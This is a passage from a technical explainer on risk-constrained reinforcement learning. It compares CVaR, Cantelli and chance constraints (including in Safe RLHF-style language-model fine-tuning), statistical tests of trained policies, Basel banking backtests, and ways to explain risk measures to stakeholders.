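At α = 2% the square root is 7, so the mean cost has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, 2.05 would be enough. The inequality requires a larger margin because it has to hold for every distribution, including lopsided ones like Fast's. Applied to the lower tail, it gives the exact probability of Fast's accidents, which is 1% for a return of −1,000 or less. At other thresholds it can be very cautious. For example, its upper bound on the probability that Fast returns 50 or less is 78%.

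This caution can sharply limit how often the robot uses Fast. If the operator wants returns below 50 in at most 5% of deliveries, the chance constraint itself allows Fast every time, the CVaR floor allows it 23% of the time, and the Cantelli version allows it about 1% of the time. The CVaR floor is never looser than the chance constraint, and the Cantelli version is never looser than the CVaR floor. Tangri and Calliess explain that the Cantelli limit comes from requiring CVaR to stay within the limit for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

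To train with this constraint, Canary needs the mean of C². A step with cost c, taken when the running total is y, increases the square of the total by c² + 2yc. With y added to the state, the mean square becomes an ordinary sum of step costs, which CPO's machinery can handle. At each update, the algorithm looks at the policies within a small step of the current one:

- If any of them meets both the Cantelli limit and the limit μ ≤ ℓ, it picks the one with the best estimated return.
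- If some meet the limit on the mean but none meets the Cantelli limit, it gets as close to the Cantelli limit as it can.
- If none meets even the limit on the mean, it reduces the mean cost.

Every episode with some cost improves Canary's estimate. The variance of a CVaR estimate, relative to the quantity being estimated, grows like 1/α as α shrinks. For a violation count it grows like 1/p, where p is the current violation rate, and for Canary it grows like 1/f, where f is the share of episodes with any cost at all. Canary therefore suits battery use, where f is 1 because every episode uses some battery. It doesn't help with the delivery robot's accidents, because f is at most 1% for them.

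### What the tail limits achieved

Tangri and Calliess compared five methods with α = 2% and 30 training runs each. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot that must run forward on a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles to avoid. The figures are averages over the second half of training:

| Method and limit | EcoAnt: violations | Reward | PointGoal: violations | Reward | IcyLake: violations | Reward |
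|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| CPO, counted violations | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO, CVaR | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO, CVaR | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Canary, Cantelli | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

Canary was the only method with an average below 2% in every task. It stayed below 2% in all 30 runs on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on both PointGoal and IcyLake. CVaR-CPO stayed below 2% in 87% of runs on PointGoal, 53% on IcyLake, and none on EcoAnt.

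A policy that meets a CVaR limit at the 2% level cannot have more than 2% violations, so the policies in the CVaR rows, which exceed 2%, did not meet the limit. The algorithm has only an estimate of the true CVaR, and that estimate tends to make the tail look better than it is. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, CVaR is the highest value over all thresholds, so an estimate from a sample uses the threshold that gives the highest value for that sample. With 100 episodes of Fast and α = 1%, for example, the estimate is the single lowest return, which is −1,000 in 63% of batches and 120 in the rest. It averages −590, while the true CVaR is −1,000.

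Canary's results need similar caution, because every run in EcoAnt and PointGoal ended in breach of the Cantelli limit. The cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, short of the required seven. Violations of the cost limit stayed rare only because most distributions need a much smaller margin than the inequality requires. Canary's estimate of the Cantelli limit is also slightly biased because it squares an estimated mean, though the bias shrinks as batches grow. The theorem that bounds how far one update can overshoot becomes useless when later costs count as much as early ones, as they did in Tangri and Calliess's experiments.

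The extra safety also reduced reward. On IcyLake, Canary earned 0.67, while CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 with violations right at 2.0%. It would be fairer to give the other algorithms a tighter target, such as 1%, and compare rewards once all of them were below 2%. The experiment also includes no method that limits only the mean cost, so it doesn't show how much better a tail limit is than an average one.

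### Earlier methods

The Lagrangian method for a CVaR limit on whole episodes comes from Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. (This is not the 2015 paper with the faulty planning shortcut.) After each batch of episodes, their algorithm makes three updates. With C for the cost, d for the limit and a bar for the average over the batch, they are

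$$
\begin{aligned}
s &\leftarrow s + a\,\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\overline{\mathbf{1}\{C \ge s\}} - 1\Big],\\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta + b\;\overline{\big[R - \tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C - s)^+\big]\,g},\\
\lambda &\leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda + c\,\Big[s + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\overline{(C - s)^+} - d\Big]\Big\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The threshold s rises when more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost of at least s, so it tracks VaR. Updates to the policy parameters θ aim to increase the return minus a penalty on cost above s, and the multiplier is updated as it is for an expected-cost constraint. The step sizes for s, θ and the multiplier satisfy a ≫ b ≫ c, so each quantity nearly settles before the next one changes much.

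The excess above s is known only when an episode ends. To learn step by step, the actor-critic version adds to the state how much of s remains, and applies the whole penalty on the last step. For a chance constraint, the final penalty is λ if the total reached the threshold and zero otherwise.

Chow and colleagues proved convergence, but only to a local optimum, and their experiments show what that can mean. A buyer had to decide when to purchase as the price moved up and down, with a limit of 3 on the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, or a matching chance constraint:

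| Method | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

The policy in the last row satisfies its chance constraint, which limits VaR but not the costs beyond it. Its VaR is well under 3, but the average cost beyond that VaR is 4. Its mean cost should have been lower, because the policy in the row above also satisfies the chance constraint and has a mean cost of 1.34. The algorithm must therefore have stopped at a poor local solution. The policy-gradient method with a CVaR limit was more conservative than necessary. It reduced CVaR to 2 when 3 was allowed, which raised the mean cost to 2.

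Chow and colleagues suggest mixing such a policy with the unlimited one until the limit is just met. This works, but an engineer has to recalculate the CVaR of the mixture. An engineer who simply interpolated between Steady's CVaR of 100 and Fast's −104 to reach the robot's floor of 50 would use Fast 24.5% of the time, and the actual CVaR would be 46, below the floor.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, took the other main route and trained a distributional critic, one that estimates the spread of future costs as well as their mean. They motivate it with an agent that chooses twice whether to move, where each move earns 1 and costs 1. If it moves with probability 90% each time, its mean cost is 1.8, within a limit of 1.95, but the total is 2 in 81% of episodes. (An excess of 0.05 is hardly a disaster, so the example is about how often an agent can break a limit that it meets on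 average.)

Their critic assumes that future cost is normally distributed. This gives CVaR a simple formula. At α = 5%, it is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, and the algorithm penalises that number instead of the mean. The formula is quick to compute at every step, but its accuracy depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose an accident does 1,000 of damage and happens 1% of the time. At α = 5% the formula gives 215, close to the true CVaR of 200, but at α = 1% it gives 275 when the true value is 1,000. Tangri and Calliess found the same problem in their tasks. In EcoAnt, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would imply a violation rate of around one in a billion, about two million times too low.

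### Language models

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which brought constrained reinforcement learning to language model fine-tuning. Ordinary RLHF uses one reward model for everything people want from a response, so it trades off helpfulness against harmlessness within a single score. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on people's judgements of which response is more helpful, and a separate cost model on their judgements of which is more harmful. It then maximises the mean reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, while keeping the mean cost below a limit. HC-RLHF, a 2025 variant, adds a test on held-out data to establish with high confidence that the limit holds, but the limit still applies to the mean cost.

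*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole cost distributions instead of means. One policy's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if they are at least as low at every quantile, including the median and the 99% quantile. Its mean cost is then also no higher, and neither is its VaR or CVaR at any α. Among the delivery robot's policies, Variable passes this test against Steady, but no mixture containing Fast can pass it.

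Requiring an improvement at every quantile is hard to train for, so their method, RAD, adds up the improvements. Let Q(u) be the u-quantile of the cost under the new policy and Q₀(u) the same quantile under the original model. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_0(u) - Q(u)\big)^+\,du \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the weights w(u) say which quantiles matter most. Equal weights correspond to the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% corresponds to CVaR at that level. Weights that rise gradually towards the worst outcomes give other spectral risk measures, the family of weighted averages of quantiles that includes CVaR. The costs come from all prompts together, so a prompt that always gets a bad response counts in the tail, as it did not in Liu and colleagues' method.

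During training, the algorithm samples responses, estimates the quantiles of their costs and gives each response a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. A multiplier sets the size of the bonuses. To make the constraint differentiable, Chittepu and colleagues smooth it with a method from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

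The constraint is weaker than the idea behind it because it counts improvements but ignores deterioration. The two robots described earlier, each with a mean damage of 25, show the problem. Suppose the original robot is the one that scrapes walls on every delivery. The other robot, which does 2,500 of damage in 1% of deliveries, improves on it by 25 at 99% of the quantiles. This adds up to 24.75, which easily passes κ = 10. Even with all the weight on the worst 10%, the crashing robot scores 22.5 and passes, although its CVaR at that level is 250 and the original's is 25. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no quantile gets worse. They report that deterioration usually fades as training converges, but the constraint does not require this.

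They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model in seven versions with different weights, and compared each with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. They also had another language model judge which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. The rest of the HarmBench comparisons were ties:

| Weights on the cost quantiles | Safe responses | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
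|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around one quantile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Rising, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the model before reinforcement learning. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method gives a higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of its seven versions gave a lower share.

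The CVaR version is the most informative. It had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower average cost in the worst 10% of responses, which is the tradeoff a tail limit should make. The reward model also rated it somewhat less helpful. It beat Safe RLHF on HarmBench by under 4 points, less than the variation between the three training runs. The power and exponential versions beat Safe RLHF by 8 to 10 points and were about as helpful.

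Part of the difference could come from the training algorithm, because Safe RLHF trained with a critic and RAD did not. Comparing versions of RAD avoids this problem. With equal weights, which target the mean, 92% of responses were safe, plus or minus 5 points between runs, compared with 97% and little variation with CVaR weights.

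## Checking that a trained policy meets its stated risk level

A policy trained under a limit can still break it, as the driving models did on their test scenes. An engineer therefore has to check the finished policy separately, in four steps:

1. Freeze the policy so that it stops learning. If it chooses at random between Fast and Steady, it keeps doing so.
2. Run fresh episodes that played no part in training or in choosing among candidate policies.
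3. Estimate the measure named in the specification, at the stated α.
4. Report a confidence bound, which is the worst value still compatible with the results at, say, 95% confidence.

A policy that keeps adjusting its multiplier after deployment needs a different test, because its caution depends on its past accidents. The engineer has to leave the adjustment running and treat a long sequence of deliveries as one episode.

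### 748 deliveries without an accident

Suppose the limit is again an accident rate of 0.4%. At that rate, the chance of n deliveries without an accident is 0.996ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 748. So 748 accident-free deliveries support a rate of at most 0.4% with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer, 750.) If one accident happens, the engineer needs 1,185 deliveries in total for the same confidence.

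A policy that meets the limit can still be likely to fail this test. The best mixture of Fast and Steady has an accident rate of exactly 0.4%, so it passes only 5% of the time. A policy with a rate of 0.1% still fails more than half the time. To give a policy at half the permitted rate a 90% chance of passing, the engineer needs a test of about 6,400 runs that allows up to 17 accidents. A designer who will have to demonstrate that a policy meets a limit should therefore train it to meet a stricter one.

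The test is demanding because it treats the policy as unsafe until the data show otherwise. If it instead treated the policy as safe by default, an engineer who sees 100 runs would need three accidents to reject a rate of 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level, and Fast would pass 92% of the time. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, describe the same choice in banking, where the regulator traditionally has to show that a bank's risk model is wrong. They suggest that banks could instead be required to show that their model beats a standard one, much as a drug company has to show that its drug works.

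Testing many candidates makes a false pass more likely. If an engineer tests 20 policies that all have an accident rate of 0.4%, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 748 runs without an accident. Requiring 1,495 accident-free runs from each candidate keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5%.

### Five measures from the same 1,000 runs

An engineer who runs Fast 1,000 times will see about ten accidents. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, differs greatly between measures:

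| Measure | True value for Fast | Standard error with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 108.8 | 3.5 |
| Mean cost (accident rate) | 1% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Variance | 12,419 | about 3,900 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 120 | essentially 0 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | −104 | about 70 |

The CVaR estimate averages the worst 50 runs, so each accident lowers it by 1,120/50 = 22.4. About 95% of such tests will have between 5 and 16 accidents, so their CVaR estimates will range from 8 down to −238.

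At α = 5%, VaR looks like the most reliable measure only because the accidents don't affect it. At α = 1%, the estimate is 120 in about 58% of tests and −1,000 in the rest. Running ten times as many episodes barely helps, because the accident rate exactly equals α.

A confidence bound on CVaR also requires an assumption about the worst possible return. Suppose 1,000 runs of Steady all return 100. The data are still compatible with a worse outcome in up to 0.3% of episodes. If the worst possible return is −1,000, the lower bound on CVaR at the 5% level is

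$$100 - \frac{0.003 \times 1{,}100}{0.05} = 34.$$

These runs therefore don't show that Steady meets the CVaR floor of 50, because that would take 1,317 such runs. If a return of −10,000 is possible, the bound after 1,000 runs is −506. Without a known worst case, there is no bound. Showing that Steady meets a VaR floor of 50 at the same level takes only 59 runs, all returning at least 50, because VaR doesn't depend on the size of a shortfall.

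Nested risk is harder to check because an engineer needs to know what can follow each state as well as the return of each episode. In *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes*, Yu, Haskell and Xu (2017) sample several possible next states from each state they visit. They note that estimating risk this way is more complex than estimating a mean.

### When a few costs dominate

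Some costs have no practical maximum, and very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common model of such a heavy tail has the probability of a cost above x fall like x^(−k), where a smaller k means a heavier tail. The measures then need different conditions:

| Measure | Finite when | Error shrinks like 1/√n when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | k > 1 | k > 2 |
| Variance | k > 2 | k > 4 |
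| VaR | always | always |
| CVaR | k > 1 | k > 2 |

At k = 3, for example, the sample mean and CVaR have finite standard errors, but the sample variance does not. At k = 1.5, halving the error in the mean or CVaR takes about eight times as many runs, instead of the usual four.

### Making accidents more common in the test

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more frequent in a simulator and then correcting for the change. In the earlier two-step accident, the robot fails to detect a pedestrian and then brakes late, each with probability 10%. An engineer can raise both probabilities to 50%, so that accidents happen in 25% of runs instead of 1%. Each accident then counts as

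$$\frac{0.1}{0.5} \times \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.04$$

of an accident. In 1,000 runs there will be about 250 accidents, and 250 × 0.04 / 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1%. The standard error of the CVaR estimate falls from about 70 to about 12, an improvement that would otherwise take about 33 times as many runs.

This works only if the original probabilities are right. If the robot actually misses 20% of pedestrians, the estimated accident rate will be half the true one, no matter how many runs the engineer adds. The altered simulator must also keep every kind of accident possible, and it should not make any kind much rarer. Suppose it makes accidents in fog more common but cuts the rate of accidents on ice from 0.1% to 0.001%. Each accident on ice then counts as 100, but about 99% of tests with 1,000 runs will contain none, so the estimate will usually be too low even though it is correct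 on average.

Extreme-value fitting uses moderately bad episodes to estimate how bad the worst can be. For many smooth distributions, the amount by which a cost C exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(C > u + y \mid C > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is (ξ = 1/k in the heavy-tailed model above). Suppose 100 of 2,000 runs cost more than 500, and the best fit has σ = 100 and ξ = 0.2. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.1% is then about 1,370, whereas the direct method would average only the two worst runs.

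But the CVaR estimate depends heavily on ξ, which has a standard error of about 0.12 with 100 runs above the threshold. With σ fixed, ξ = 0 gives a CVaR of about 990 and ξ = 0.4 gives about 2,240. A full fit would also adjust σ, which would narrow the range somewhat.

The method also assumes that extreme costs continue the pattern of moderate ones, so it is useless for Fast, which has no moderate losses. An engineer could instead fit a graded quantity, such as the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian, but would then have to assume that accidents continue the pattern of near misses.

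### Scoring a forecast of risk

Two simulators may give different estimates of the same policy's tail risk. An engineer can find out which is better by comparing their forecasts with real deliveries, but this requires a score whose average is lowest only when the forecast equals the true value of the risk measure. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a score exists.

The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the score. VaR is elicitable too when the quantile is unique. For a forecast v and a return R, one suitable score is

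$$S(v, R) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{R \le v\} - \alpha\big)(v - R).$$

At α = 5%, this score penalizes a forecast by 95% of the shortfall when the return is below the forecast and by 5% of the excess when it is above. For Fast, the correct forecast of 120 has an average score of 10.6, while a forecast of 100 scores 11.4.

No such score exists for CVaR alone. To see why, take a policy called Patchy that returns 0 in 2.5% of episodes and 200 in the rest. Its CVaR at the 5% level is 100, the same as Steady's. If CVaR had a score, a forecast of 100 would be the best for each policy. It would also be the best for an equal mixture of the two, because the mixture's average score is the average of the separate ones. But the mixture returns 0 in 1.25% of episodes and 100 in another 50%, so its CVaR is

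$$\frac{0.0125 \times 0 + 0.0375 \times 100}{0.05} = 75.$$

The score would reward the wrong forecast. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that variance fails for the same reason. A policy that always returns 100 and one that always returns 200 both have zero variance, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 2,500.

A forecaster who gives both VaR and CVaR can still receive a valid score. Fissler and colleagues give a family of scores that includes

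$$S(v, e, R) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{R \le v\} - \alpha\big)(v - R) + G(e)\Big[e - v + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}(v - R)^+\Big] - H(e),$$

where v is the VaR forecast, e is the CVaR forecast, G is a positive, increasing function such as the exponential, and H is its integral. The mean of v − (v − R)⁺/α is Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold expression, which is highest when v is VaR and then equals CVaR. The best v is therefore VaR, whatever e is. With v fixed there, the derivative of the average score with respect to e is G′(e)(e − CVaR), which is zero when e is CVaR.

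The score applies to the pair, so it cannot rank two CVaR forecasts separately from their accompanying VaR forecasts, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes. We can still test a single CVaR claim. Fissler and colleagues agree with earlier work that elicitability matters for comparing forecasts but not for verifying one model.

Comparing forecasts can reveal a weakness that verifying one forecast misses. Fissler and colleagues simulated returns whose mean changed daily, with one forecaster who knew each day's mean and another who knew only the long-run distribution. Ordinary tests on 250 days of data tended to accept the less informed forecasts, which were correct on average, even when the better ones were available as a benchmark. Similarly, a simulator that assigns every delivery a 1% accident rate can pass a test of the overall rate even if the rate is 2%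 on half the routes and zero on the others.

### Expected shortfall for capital, VaR for checking

Banks face both problems when they calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. In May 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) cited VaR's "inability to capture 'tail risk'" and chose expected shortfall at 97.5% (α = 2.5%) to replace VaR at 99%. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations respectively.

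The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) added the change to the standard. Its 2019 replacement, which has the same title, set a start date of 1 January 2022, but the Committee later moved this to 1 January 2023.

The capital rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now use expected shortfall, but the backtesting rules still use VaR. Backtesting compares past forecasts with what happened. A bank counts the days in the past year, about 250 trading days, on which its loss exceeded the 99% VaR forecast for that day:

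| Days above VaR | Zone | Multiplier on capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the supervisor may disallow the model |

A correct model stays in the green zone about 89% of the time. But a model whose risk estimate is exceeded on 2% of days, twice as often as it should be, still stays there about 44% of the time. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so it is weak evidence about the expected shortfall that determines the capital.

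Counting exceedances at more than one level takes more account of how severe losses are. The Basel Committee requires counts at both 97.5% and 99% for each trading desk, and a desk loses permission to use its model for capital if it has more than 30 exceedances at 97.5% or more than 12 at 99%. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes counting at several levels as an indirect test of expected shortfall, because an average of VaRs at several levels approximates it. These counts still ignore how far a loss goes beyond the most extreme level.

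### When deployment differs from the test

A confidence bound applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a robot has accidents on 0.1% of deliveries in dry weather and 3% of deliveries on ice. A test in July can support the claim that the robot meets the 0.4% limit, but if 15% of winter deliveries involve ice, the winter accident rate will be about 0.5%.

Banks had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Basel Committee, they based their risk estimates on current market conditions and so entered the crisis with too little capital. The committee now requires expected shortfall to reflect the worst 12 months for the bank's portfolio in a record going back to at least 2007. The equivalent for the robot is to report its risk for the worst winter on record instead of the average day.

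If the engineer knows that no event will be more than m times as likely in deployment as in the test, the test results give a lower bound on CVaR in deployment. The adversary that defines CVaR can multiply the deployment probabilities by up to 1/α, which makes them at most m/α times the test probabilities. The CVaR in deployment at level α is therefore at least the CVaR in the test at level α/m. For Fast with α = 5% and m = 2, the bound is −328 instead of −104. Estimating it uses only the worst 2.5% of test runs instead of the worst 5%, so there are half as many runs to average.

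The simulator should also be checked against real data. The Basel Committee requires banks to compare the daily profits and losses from each trading desk's risk model with those from revaluing the same positions at actual market prices. Similarly, an engineer can replay recorded deliveries in the simulator and compare the results with what happened, though a match on ordinary days is weak evidence that the simulator models accidents accurately.

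### The luck of the training data

Testing a frozen policy misses another source of risk, because different training data would have produced a different policy. Suppose training produces Steady half the time and Patchy the other half, depending on which episodes the agent saw. A test of either policy gives a CVaR of 100. But if an operator trains a separate robot for each of many cities, the CVaR over all the robots' deliveries is 75, as it was for the mixture.

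Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, call this difference of 25 the sample-risk premium. They split the excess tail risk of a learning method, compared with the best decision under known probabilities, into two parts:

- the average amount by which the CVaR of the chosen decisions is worse than the best possible CVaR;
- the premium, which is the further loss when CVaR covers the training data and the outcome together.

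The premium comes from using a single tail threshold for all the decisions. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression, testing each frozen policy separately allows the best threshold for each, while testing them all together requires one shared threshold. The premium is zero if the same threshold is best for every policy, and it is always zero for the mean.

In one of their examples, a shop orders stock at half the selling price, with demand spread evenly between 0 and 1. It chooses the order with the best CVaR at α = 10% in its past data. If the shop knew the demand distribution, its best average profit in the worst 10% of cases would be 0.0125. With 110 past observations, it loses about 78% of that profit, and the premium accounts for about three quarters of the loss. With 6,430 observations, it loses only about 11%, and the premium accounts for 97% of the loss. More data improves the orders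 faster than it shrinks the premium.

Across their numerical examples, the premium made up about 74% to 97% of the excess risk, though the excess itself can be small. These percentages don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because the examples involve a single numerical decision and independent data from an unchanging distribution, while a reinforcement learning agent makes many decisions and its actions affect the data it sees.

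An operator who installs one frozen policy everywhere needs the CVaR of that policy. An operator who retrains for every city should repeat the whole training process, for example 20 times with fresh data, and calculate CVaR from the pooled returns. Averaging the 20 separate CVaRs would leave out the added risk from differences between the trained policies.

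## What stakeholders can be told under each formulation

Someone asking about the delivery robot may want to know what objective its designer set, how much risk remains, or why it took a particular action. An operator can answer only the first question from the training objective, by naming the reward, the risk measure, the level α and any limit, all of which the designer fixed before training. The remaining risk depends on the trained policy, which may have missed its target, so the operator has to test the policy to estimate it.

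To explain a single action, an operator needs to know the situation, the alternatives and what the agent predicted for each. Knowing the objective may not help much. Under the limit of four accidents per 1,000 deliveries, the best policy chooses between Fast and Steady at random, so the answer to "why did it drive fast on my street?" is that a random draw picked Fast. An agent that maximises the CVaR of whole episodes can be just as hard to explain, because it may take a risk now in response to bad luck earlier in the same episode.

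### A sentence for each formulation

Here is what the operator could say about the robot's aim under six formulations, with the mistake that a listener is most likely to make:

| Formulation | Plain sentence | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | "We trained the robot to earn a high average return and to keep its returns close to that average." | The robot avoids only bad surprises. |
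| VaR, α = 5% | "We trained the robot to raise the return that it reaches on at least 95 deliveries in 100." | That return is the worst case. |
| CVaR, α = 5% | "We trained the robot to raise the average return of its worst 5 deliveries in 100." | No delivery returns less than that average. |
| Expected-cost limit | "We trained the robot to earn as much as it can with an average of at most 4 accidents per 1,000 deliveries." | No set of 1,000 deliveries will include more than 4 accidents. |
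| Chance constraint | "We trained the robot to earn as much as it can while returning less than 50 on at most 5 deliveries in 100." | Those 5 deliveries fall only a little short of 50. |
| CVaR limit | "We trained the robot to earn as much as it can while its worst 5 deliveries in 100 return at least 50 on average." | No delivery returns less than 50. |

The variance sentence is easy to say, but a manager can't picture what the weight λ means. Reporting the standard deviation instead can mislead a listener who imagines a bell curve. Fast has a mean return of 108.8 and a standard deviation of about 111, so that listener will conclude that a return of −1,000, ten standard deviations below the mean, practically never happens, when in fact it happens once in 100 deliveries.

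Under VaR, stakeholders can be told that Fast returns at least 120 on 95 deliveries in 100. That sounds reassuring, but a manager who mistakes 120 for the worst case will set nothing aside for accidents.

CVaR does take accidents into account, but Fast's CVaR of −104 is not the return of any single delivery, since every delivery returns either 120 or −1,000. A manager who checks the figure against the latest 100 deliveries may also be puzzled, because the average of the worst five will be 120 with no accidents, −104 with one and −328 with two, and the chance of exactly one is only 37%. Specialists also describe CVaR loosely. Gagne and Dayan write in their abstract that it "quantifies worst-case outcomes", which a newcomer could easily take to mean the single worst outcome.

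A limit on the average number of accidents still allows more accidents than that in a particular batch. A robot with an accident rate of exactly 0.4% will have more than four accidents in about 37% of batches of 1,000 deliveries. The limit also doesn't apply to each delivery, since the accident rate is still 1% whenever the robot uses Fast.

The chance constraint and the CVaR limit both contain the number 50, which a listener may mistake for the lowest possible return. Fast meets the chance constraint even though its accidents return −1,000, and the best policy under the CVaR limit still has an accident once in about 440 deliveries. In both cases the operator can prevent the mistake by also stating how bad an accident is and how often to expect one.

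People can take a rate such as "one accident in 250 deliveries" to mean that accidents come on a schedule. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in any 250 deliveries is 63%, and an accident yesterday does not make one less likely today. The term "100-year flood" can mislead in the same way. It means a flood level that has a 1% chance of being reached in any given year, so someone who lives at that level for 30 years has a 26% chance of at least one such flood, and two can come in consecutive years. It may help to give the expected number of accidents over a period that matters to the listener. At 5,000 deliveries a year, a rate of one in 250 means about 20 accidents a year.

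### Which measures researchers find easy to explain

Wang and Chapman compared risk measures by explainability, alongside their axioms and the computation they require. In their view, CVaR, VaR and the mean-variance objective have intuitive interpretations, and the others are less straightforward:

| Measure | Interpretation given by Wang and Chapman |
|---|---|
| CVaR | The average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases |
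| VaR | A quantile of the distribution |
| Variance penalty | Deviation from the mean |
| Exponential utility | Aversion to large variance, if the approximation holds |
| Other expected utilities | The decision-maker's own preferences |
| Nested risk | Difficult to describe intuitively in general |

The main difference for stakeholders is how easily the parameter can be explained. With CVaR, α = 5% refers to the worst five cases in 100, and a manager can say whether five is too many. The parameter of exponential utility is harder to interpret because its link to variance often fails for rare disasters.

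Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost for Risk-Averse Safety*, argue along similar lines. They point out that an engineer who has a specific safety requirement to meet will struggle to attach a precise meaning to the parameter of exponential utility. They also consider CVaR more intuitive than the other spectral measures. VaR has a clear meaning for them too, though it ignores severity. (Chapman co-wrote both papers, so they don't count as two independent opinions.)

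A designer can explain exponential utility better than this comparison implies by describing the choices it leads to and leaving out the parameter. Its score is the certain return that the agent would accept in exchange for the gamble, so it is in the same units as the return. With β = 0.001, the robot values Fast the same as a certain return of 99.6. It would give up 5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 100, and 434 if the amount at stake were 1,000. A manager can say whether that seems too timid without knowing what β is. This explanation needs several examples, while CVaR can be explained in one sentence, but the examples also show how quickly the amount the agent would give up grows with the stakes.

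Researchers disagree about variance. Wang and Chapman call the mean-variance objective intuitive, but Chapman and her co-authors describe it as only a heuristic for how likely and severe rare outcomes are. In *SafeAR* (2023), Wu, Sharma and colleagues write that the mean and variance of a cost can be "misleading or hard to interpret" because costs need not follow a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues' system recommends steps that would change a machine-learning model's decision to refuse someone a loan. In one example, the applicant can change jobs, which has the lowest expected cost but a 10% chance of unemployment, or study part-time and then save, which has a higher expected cost but is safer. The aim is to let applicants choose according to their own tolerance for risk, so the system has to describe the risk to them.

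Wu and colleagues give a sample sentence for each measure. A VaR of 5.6 means that the cost is at most 5.6 with 95% probability. A CVaR of 8.4 means that the cost averages 8.4 when it exceeds its 95% quantile. Applied to Fast, their wording for CVaR would give −1,000, the average return on deliveries that fall below 120. Fast's CVaR is −104, but −1,000 may be more useful to a listener, as long as the operator adds that it applies to one delivery in 100.

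Their system also shows that the measure in the explanation doesn't have to be the one in the objective. It plans with the mean and the standard deviation, then reports VaR and CVaR. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the results were:

| Weight on the standard deviation | Mean cost | Variance | VaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 3.49 | 7.00 | 8.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.81 | 1.19 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
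| 0.75 | 3.87 | 0.65 | 5.40 | 6.67 |

The middle plan has a lower mean cost and a better tail than the last plan, but an applicant who saw only the variance would think the last plan was the safest. The gap in the mean is large. The difference in the tail is uncertain because each row comes from 100 simulated trials, at most five of which lie beyond the 95% quantile.

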